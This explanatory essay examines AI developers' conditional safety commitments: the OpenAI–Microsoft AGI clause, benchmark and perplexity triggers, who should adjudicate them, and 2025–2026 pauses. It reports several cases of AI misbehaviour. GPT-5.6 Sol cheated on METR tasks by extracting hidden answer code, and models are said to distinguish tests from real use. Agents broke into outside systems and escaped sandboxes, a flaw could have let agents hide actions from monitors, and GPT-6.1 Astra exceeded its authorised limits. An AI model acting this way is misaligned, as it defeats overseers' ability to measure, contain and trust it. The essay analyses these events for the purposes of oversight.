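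According to the same account, OpenAI's leaders thought AGI was realistic in the medium term, while Microsoft's leaders thought it was so remote that they risked little by agreeing. If-then commitments appeal to people for the same reason. But the agreement came under strain once AGI seemed closer. By 2025, Altman was suggesting that it might arrive that year, and Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and built its Copilot products on OpenAI's models. The two companies discussed dropping the clause. OpenAI had originally wanted the clause in order to keep AGI out of commercial use, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

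Both tests had faults. The board could cut off its own company's largest partner by declaring AGI. The $100 billion figure came from the profits investors were entitled to, according to a passage Willison quotes, so it suited a contract about when OpenAI had repaid them. It would be a poor sign of danger, because a model might help someone build a weapon years before it earned close to that much. The $100 billion test was also less objective than it looks, since judging whether a system can generate that sum requires a sales forecast.

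In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Fortune reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including AGI models, until 2032, but would lose access to OpenAI's research methods in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself. OpenAI said it would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft "until the expert panel verifies AGI".

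OpenAI therefore still had a reason to judge that AGI had arrived early, and Microsoft had a reason to judge that it had arrived late, so a panel with no stake was a sensible remedy. But the companies don't appear to have said who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would use. The panel also had no evident power to raise the question itself, so it could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too soon but could do nothing if OpenAI made no declaration. With a safety promise, the greater risk is usually that the company won't declare that the trigger has been met.

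The panel seems never to have issued a ruling. Some months later, OpenAI was still saying that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the contract again so that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm's commentary, concludes that this removed the AGI condition. When Brockman said in September that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, his opinion did not affect the payments.

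In seven years the parties had gone from trusting a board with a stake in the outcome, to appointing a panel, to fixing a date and a sum of money. This suggests that AGI was too unclear for either of them to stake large payments on it, though they also had other motives for the last change. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other companies' clouds, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it. A date also gave both sides predictable finances, which was much of what they wanted. A developer can't replace a safety trigger with a date as easily, because a dangerous model could arrive well before that date.

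### Six kinds of trigger

A company can use a narrower trigger than AGI, but each kind has its own weaknesses. The entries in this table are rough judgments.

| Trigger | Typical false alarm | Typical miss | How a company could game it | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Progress slows unexpectedly | Forecasters share a blind spot | Choose the forecasters | Months or years |
| Benchmark score | The model does well on test questions but badly at real work | The danger lies outside the benchmark | Choose the test conditions, or train for the test | Some, unless scores jump |
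| Dangerous-capability test | The test is easier than the real task | Testers fail to draw out the ability | Test half-heartedly | Usually before release |
| "Cannot rule out" danger | Frequent, because weak tests set it off too | The company wrongly thinks it has ruled the danger out | Lower its standard for ruling out | More than when danger must be shown |
| Observed incident | Staff misread a harmless event | Nobody notices, or the first incident is a catastrophe | Monitor less, or report less | None for the first incident |
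| Calendar date | Nothing dangerous has happened by then | The danger comes sooner | Almost impossible, except by changing the date | Exact, but unrelated to danger |

Benchmark scores depend on the software around the model. Tech Trenches describes tests by the security company Endor Labs in which Claude Fable 5 scored 59.8 per cent for working code with one coding tool and 72.6 per cent with another. A commitment that took effect at 65 per cent would apply with the second tool but not the first. Scores can also jump between releases. OpenAI's published score on AutomationBench went from 13.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4 with GPT-6 Astra, so a trigger set at 30 might have given no warning.

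Companies also choose which scores to publish. OpenAI's own benchmark, GDPval, covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and is closer to the Charter's definition of AGI than most tests. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left it out of both the Astra announcement and the accompanying safety document. There may be an innocent reason, but a benchmark can work as a trigger only if the developer has to run it and report the result.

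Tests for dangerous abilities are becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves differently when tested could have a dangerous ability that nobody finds until after its release.

Incidents are harder to dispute, but a lack of incidents is ambiguous. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could notice misbehaviour and was willing to report it. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. A commitment based on observed misbehaviour could therefore stop being triggered either because the models had improved or because they had become better at hiding what they did.

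Fixed dates are useful for scheduling reviews of work, though a date alone is a bad reason to stop it. If a company must check every March whether its trigger has been met, nobody has to be the first to raise the awkward question.

### One scoring choice

METR's evaluation also shows how much a scoring detail can change a result. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would take, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

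GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, and the results are compared here with a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Over the invented 40-hour threshold? |
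|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Each choice is defensible. One reason to count the attempt as a failure is that a model that steals the answer hasn't shown it can do the task. But it has shown some skill at finding weaknesses in software, which would matter a lot if the threshold concerned cyberattacks. Discarding the attempts avoids the question, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

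METR's standard rule was already to count cheating as failure. If a developer's commitment had relied on that rule, nobody could have chosen a more convenient one afterwards. GPT-5.6's result would have been 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. However, METR didn't consider even this figure robust. Fixing the scoring in advance prevents people from reinterpreting a result, but it doesn't make the test itself reliable.

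METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, couldn't fully automate AI research, and hadn't reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for self-improvement. This judgment was probably reasonable, but a numerical threshold is meant to make such judgments unnecessary.

### The grey zone

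In METR's case there was enough other evidence to reach a conclusion. Often there isn't, and the tests don't show whether a model is safe or dangerous.

Suppose a company considers its model dangerous if it raises beginners' success rate at a step in making a weapon by 10 percentage points. In a hypothetical trial, 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 9 of 50 succeed with it. The rise is 8 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −5.5 to +21.5, so the model may not help at all, or it may help by twice the threshold. If the rise stayed at 8 points, the company would need about 2,300 people in each group, which few companies could recruit, to show that the true figure was below 10.

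The outcome then depends on which side has the burden of proof. On the same evidence, a company will continue if it has to stop only when it has shown danger, but will stop if it has to show safety before continuing. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

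The default also affects how hard a company looks for evidence of danger. A company that may continue until someone proves danger gains nothing from an expensive trial, since the trial can only stop it. If uncertainty itself burdens the company, it has a reason to fund better evidence. This favours "cannot rule out" as a trigger, as long as the required response isn't too burdensome. Several companies applied this standard in 2025. When tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, they added safeguards and released the models. They would have found it much harder to accept a long pause on the same evidence.

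A commitment can account for this by tying stronger responses to stronger evidence. If a test was inconclusive, the company could add safeguards and pay for another test by a set date, since without a deadline it could leave the question open indefinitely. If the second test was also inconclusive, an outsider would decide what to do.

### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI's latest proposed trigger avoids most of the problems of testing individual abilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, OpenAI called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it with other evaluations.

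A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the formula gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which in this example would be about 1.39. The table converts OpenAI's figures back to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

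| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to set a first limit and stay within it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A perplexity limit could give early warning, because developers can measure perplexity before they train a model to follow instructions or use tools. Their researchers already track it closely.

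Perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1/4,096, so they predict it equally well. If one splits the sentence into six tokens, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into four, its perplexity is 8, which makes it look much less capable. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, notes that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the size of its model's vocabulary. A developer approaching a limit could raise it the same way to make its model look weaker.

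Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. In the example, both models would then get the same score. But the choice of text would still matter. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Infocom. A rival's model might also do badly on that code just because it had never seen OpenAI's coding style. Microsoft could compare the models directly because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Suleyman called this a special case.

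Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, including training models to reason at length. A limit just below GPT-4's score could have missed all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, which is one reason to combine perplexity with other tests.

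A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the measure can favour a more confident model over a more accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. The first gives the right option a probability of 0.6 every time, while the second gives it 0.95 on nine questions and 0.3 on the tenth. The first model gets every question right and has a perplexity of 1.67, but the second gets one wrong and has a lower perplexity of 1.18.

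Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score, either. Pachocki expects transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A limit in that range may be a wise precaution against unknown abilities, but a developer under commercial pressure could easily call it arbitrary. Pachocki also expects small improvements to matter more as models near the lowest possible score, so small measurement errors would matter more too.

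The condition for going past the limit is the least precise part of the proposal. OpenAI wants the first condition to concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. But Pachocki didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI's safety document for Astra reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", but also that monitoring based only on the model's actions had improved. A company could use the same document to argue that it had met the condition or that it hadn't. If the condition stays vague, a company could rationalize going past even an exact limit by claiming to have met the condition.

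Perplexity is therefore more useful for deciding when outsiders should examine a model than for deciding whether a company should stop. Altman seems to accept that much remains to be done. In Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, he is quoted calling the proposal "a high-level idea" and saying the details would matter a lot.

### Who should judge

Since none of these triggers removes judgment, the choice of adjudicator matters at least as much as the wording.

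| Adjudicator | Access to evidence | Interest in the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Full | Very large | May sincerely reach the profitable answer |
| Internal safety group | Nearly full | Jobs and often shares | Management can overrule it |
| Board committee | Mostly what management provides | Varies; may hold shares | Depends on the people it is checking |
| Rival | Little | Large | Gains from restricting a competitor |
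| Outside panel | Whatever its contract allows | Small, if its income is secure | The company may choose it or limit what it publishes |
| Government institute | Whatever the law or an agreement allows | Political | Ministers may press it to be lenient or harsh |
| Court | Can order disclosure | None, normally | Slow, and needs clear wording and someone to sue |

The people who know most about a model generally gain most from releasing it. An outside panel is the natural compromise, but it depends on the company for information. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says both sides understood this as a check for secrets, and that its conclusions didn't change as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat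 the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Several parties can share the work of judging a trigger. An internal safety group is well placed to notice a problem, and a rival can challenge a doubtful claim, though it shouldn't decide the case. An outside panel could then rule, and a court could step in if the company withheld evidence. The panel should be able to open a case without a declaration from the company, which the October 2025 agreement doesn't seem to have allowed. Like the committees that monitor drug trials, it should see the results before the company's managers do.

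### A redrafted trigger for the assist clause

OpenAI could apply these lessons to its promise to help a rival that is close to AGI. The redraft below is an illustration with invented numbers.

> Every March and September, METR will test the best models of OpenAI and of each consenting rival, including unreleased models, on 200 work projects that would each take an experienced professional about a month. METR will draw the projects from different occupations in proportion to total wages paid. Experts who don't know who or what did the work will compare it with a professional's. METR will count cheating as failure and report it separately. The assist clause applies if, in two successive rounds, the same rival's model equals or beats the professional on at least 30 per cent of projects and scores at least 10 points more than OpenAI's. METR must also find that the rival has kept its published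 safety commitments for a year. If METR can't reach a conclusion, OpenAI will not begin training a more capable model until METR has repeated the test.

Using wages gives "most economically valuable work" a definite meaning. A score above 50 per cent would count as AGI, so 30 per cent counts as close. OpenAI's own score would show whether Brockman was right in September. Two rounds are necessary because the lead can change within weeks. The gap is 10 points because, with 200 projects, chance could easily move the difference between scores of 30 and 20 per cent by about 8 points. METR is a plausible judge because it has staff inside Anthropic and is due to study a training run at OpenAI, but it hasn't agreed to do any of this.

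The main numbers are still guesses. If scores jump as they did on AutomationBench, a rival could go from well below 30 per cent to above 50 between rounds. Waiting for a second result might then use up the time the clause was meant to provide. Testing month-long projects would also be slow and expensive. A shorter test would be cheaper but less like a real job.

A rival might refuse to take part, or train its model on similar projects to win OpenAI's help. It would also have to trust METR with secrets valuable to competitors. METR could reduce the risk of a leak by telling OpenAI only whether the clause applied, but OpenAI would then have to abandon its most valuable work because of evidence it couldn't see.

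"Value-aligned" is harder to define in a way that can be tested. Keeping its safety commitments shows that a developer is reliable, but a company with weak commitments would pass that test more easily than one with strict ones. METR could judge the commitments themselves, but it would then need a view on what a good future with AGI looks like, which no test can supply.

The new trigger also doesn't specify how much help OpenAI must give, or what it should do if the leading developer is careless. OpenAI could still repeal the clause just before a round it expected to lose, unless it agreed now that any change would take effect only after the next two rounds.

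## What AI developers did when their conditions came near

AI developers have come close to several of the conditions they set for themselves, though none of those conditions was as exact as the ones in that redraft. In some cases a developer applied its commitment as written, or as a precaution before anyone had shown that the trigger was met. In others it revised the commitment before it took effect, or failed to keep it. Several of the best-known pauses of 2026 were unplanned decisions that no earlier rule required. Such a pause may be a sensible response to an accident, but it doesn't count as keeping an advance commitment.

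### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and switched on its ASL-3 safeguards the same day. It had designed them for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. In one of its tests, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those who had only the internet.

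Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as past the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. The company added filters that checked requests and answers in real time, and it tightened security for its model weights. The filters used some computing power and blocked some harmless questions. They don't seem to have delayed the launch, because Anthropic had been preparing them for months.

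The security half of the case reflects less well on Anthropic. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and exempted Anthropic from having to stop thefts by more kinds of insider. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether it could have met the earlier standard by then. If it couldn't, the old wording would have forced it to delay Opus 4 or admit a breach. Otherwise, it lost some credibility for very little benefit. In March it had also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, shortly before it would have had to keep that promise.

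### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" models

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later. In June 2025 it had described how it was preparing for models that might reach the "High" threshold for biology. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, with added monitoring and stricter refusals. OpenAI treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

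By then, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibited releasing a High model until safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" its risks. A Critical model also needed such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. This left more to judgment than the 2023 requirement of a "high" score or lower, and OpenAI had also removed the "low" and "medium" levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that those two levels triggered nothing in practice, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous each model was. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out the more serious problem that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

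On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical cyberattack abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its use for risky actions, and paused any internal work on it that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

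OpenAI formally designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 newer flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. It launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the launch. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

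OpenAI's decision on Astra is the clearest case of a developer applying a threshold as written. It judged that the model was Critical, despite a strong commercial reason to decide that it fell just short. But OpenAI worked out which safeguards a Critical model needed in the same weeks as it was assessing Astra, and then judged for itself that it had them. On one set of requests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI relied on other filters and monitoring to stop the rest. The framework didn't set a required figure that people outside the company could compare with this result.

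### OpenAI's pause in August

The rule about Critical models explains only some of the work OpenAI paused that summer. In July, during a cyber evaluation, some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI first paused the use of its most capable models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error) on its latest models intended for release.

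OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown, the incident and the early evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the incident alone. The second explanation seems better, since the framework required safeguards for models past a threshold but had no provision for stopping after a break-in. The restrictions on Astra did follow fairly directly from the framework.

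OpenAI says the new security work involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. If its new monitors flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm, and otherwise were expected to pause the activity. This rule is itself a small if-then commitment, with an unusually clear deadline.

The two-week pause ended once OpenAI had strengthened its research systems. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer. It was still defining its new security requirements after the pause began, so staff who wanted to resume could have influenced the standard they had to meet. There is no evidence that they lowered it, but a company can avoid that risk by setting its conditions for restarting before it pauses.

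### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Just over three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. On 20 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses in which they had access to tools. The pause was again a direct response to an incident. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

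OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found software flaws and faulty settings that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and isolated the environments more strictly. The pause uncovered real problems, but those problems also suggest that the company had been too confident when it restarted in August.

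OpenAI published its account of the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses from a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this. OpenAI later said the September pause had a "real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

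The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had abandoned a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for respecting such limits much more often than its predecessor. OpenAI still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back while it needed more time to meet its safety standards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November.

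If GPT-6.1 is also Critical in cybersecurity, which seems likely for a successor to Astra, the framework prohibited its release without adequate protection against unauthorised actions. OpenAI would then have applied its commitment as written, and sacrificed much more than in 2025 by giving up a planned product. But OpenAI referred only to its "safety standards", which might mean the framework or something it had decided more recently. It has since introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If OpenAI publishes them, they could make it easier to trace the next such decision to a rule.

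### Anthropic's pause and its six-week delay

Anthropic's first pause also came after incidents. In late July it disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions against real organisations during faulty cybersecurity tests, which it had deliberately run without the models' usual cyber safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause covered only the riskier reinforcement learning environments.

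Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that during the pause, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, researchers who normally trained new models worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its usual work, and most of the paused work had resumed by the start of September. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this and no longer contained a general promise to pause.

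On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment before training the next generation, and it needed the time to reach that standard.

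Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google kept releasing models in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

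One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, which is better evidence than either comment. But the prospectus doesn't show how much Anthropic lost by the delay, since a company loses less by postponing a run if it has other work for its researchers and chips.

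The delay resembles an if-then commitment that the company kept, since Anthropic set a standard, found that it fell short, and waited. But outsiders learned of the standard and the delay together, and they don't know exactly what the standard is. They can't tell whether Anthropic adopted the standard first and then accepted the consequences, or chose a delay it could tolerate and then described it as following a standard. The case therefore belongs with the unplanned decisions, although Anthropic could change that by publishing the conditions for starting the run before January.

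Amodei also made a broader promise in the same essay. He still opposes a pause in AI development, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, but he wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi objected that Amodei hadn't explained why he expected to notice if he was wrong, or why Anthropic would then stop. The promise also takes effect only if people who benefit from continuing come to believe that AI can't be built safely.

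### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Some promises had no trigger, so developers couldn't claim that the time to keep them hadn't come. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

In May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Fortune soon reported that it never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

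The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and 1,000 by July 2027. The pledged 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be 20 units, or 2 per cent of the later total. OpenAI could claim that it will still have spent that much on alignment across the whole company by then. But it made the pledge to attract researchers to a particular team, which no longer exists. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what it spent, so the best evidence is the reports of people who were there, which indicate that it missed its pledge.

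### Late safety reports and the Seoul commitments

Developers have also missed promises that would have been easy to keep. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report for it until about three weeks later. Google described the early version as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a full safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report about six weeks later.

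These reports matter most before or at a launch, when readers can still object. A company that publishes late also learns, before committing itself in writing, whether anyone has noticed a problem. The explanations from Google and OpenAI may be sincere, but a company can stretch the words "experimental" and "frontier" to fit its timetable.

The Seoul commitments were more ambitious. In May 2024, at a summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. The frameworks had to set out thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

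About a dozen of the 20 signatories had published something by the spring of 2025. xAI published a draft framework, which it promised to finish within three months but did not replace until August. Mistral and Zhipu were among the signatories that appear to have missed the deadline altogether. But several companies that had no framework before the Seoul summit wrote one afterward, many of them just before the deadline. The deadline and the summit's publicity probably contributed.

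The signatories promised not to build a model whose risks they couldn't control. The promise applies only above thresholds that each company chooses, and no signatory is known to have cancelled a model because of it.

### The companies' White House scores

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence about ordinary promises. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and marking AI-generated images and sound.

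Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scored a point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two of the researchers scored every question independently and agreed 75.6 per cent of the time. The whole group settled their disagreements by discussion.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, and Apple came last with 13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74 per cent, while the other companies averaged 41.

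Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking generated content, mainly because those that made no images or sound automatically received full marks. They averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws. The study gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results, because it gives Palantir no points on this commitment in one place and full marks in another. Both averages are low, since at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

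A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have excellent security but prefer not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments required public reports. But the scoring was generous in other respects. Companies got credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that worked against it, and belonging to a government consortium was enough to score on one question about sharing information.

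Some of the commitments were too vague to score confidently. For example, the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues decided that only Google and Inflection had shown that they did this, not OpenAI, which scored highest overall. The commitments also mostly describe continuing duties, so the scores don't show what a company will do once a condition is met that requires it to stop.

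### The cases together

| Date | Case | What prompted the action or test | Cost or shortfall, and outcome | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power | Its own promise | Team reportedly got far less; disbanded in May 2024 | Missed |
| 2023–2024 | White House commitments | Promises to the government | Average public score of 53% | Partly kept; the rest missed or undocumented |
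| February 2025 | Seoul promise to publish frameworks | Deadline of the Paris summit | About a dozen of 20 companies published | Missed by the others |
| March–July 2025 | Safety reports from Google, OpenAI and xAI | Product launches | Two reports three to six weeks late; no full report for GPT-4.1 | Missed or disputed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's promise to define the next level's tests | ASL-3 approaching | Promise dropped | Revised before it applied |
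| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard | ASL-3 approaching | Fewer insiders to guard against | Revised before it applied |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Danger it couldn't rule out | Filters and security; no known delay | Applied as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's "High" designation in biology | Possible danger | Monitoring and refusals; no known delay | Applied as a precaution |
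| February 2026 | Anthropic's promise to pause | Higher thresholds approaching | Promise dropped | Revised before it applied |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI's two-week training pause | Hugging Face incident | Delayed research; resumed under stricter controls | Unplanned |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's limits on work with Astra | Critical level it couldn't rule out | Some work paused; large run resumed on 28 August | Applied as a precaution |
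| August 2026 | Anthropic's paused training environments | Incidents during tests | Staff moved; most work soon resumed | Unplanned |
| September 2026 | Astra designated "Critical" | Test results | Extra safeguards and limited access; released on 3 September | Applied as written, by OpenAI's own judgment |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's second training pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days; resumed on 1 October after repairs | Unplanned |
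| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Model exceeded its authorised limits in tests | Lost the October release; still held back on 18 November | Unclear: as written or unplanned |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's delay of pre-training | New internal standard | At least six weeks; due to end in January | Unplanned |

The table leaves out OpenAI's assist clause, which the company is not known to have invoked. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, a strict reader could say the ASL-3 policy was applied as written, because it called for caution when tests were inconclusive.

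### Preparation and embarrassment

On a favourable reading, commitments have most of their effect before anyone invokes them. Anthropic's filters and OpenAI's biology safeguards were ready on launch day because both companies had named the danger in advance and assigned people to prepare for it. If either company had waited for proof that its model could help make a weapon, it would probably have released the model without those protections. Karnofsky likewise credits Anthropic's policy with getting its filters built.

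Named thresholds also seem to have made bad news harder to ignore. Once OpenAI had a written description of a Critical model, somebody had to compare Astra with it. The company published its doubts within a day of forming them, although it could have spent weeks asking for more tests.

The evidence that embarrassment holds developers to their commitments is weaker. Google and xAI did publish their missing reports after complaints, but embarrassment that works only after a launch does little to protect users during it. Criticism didn't restore the Superalignment team's computing power or Anthropic's promise to pause.

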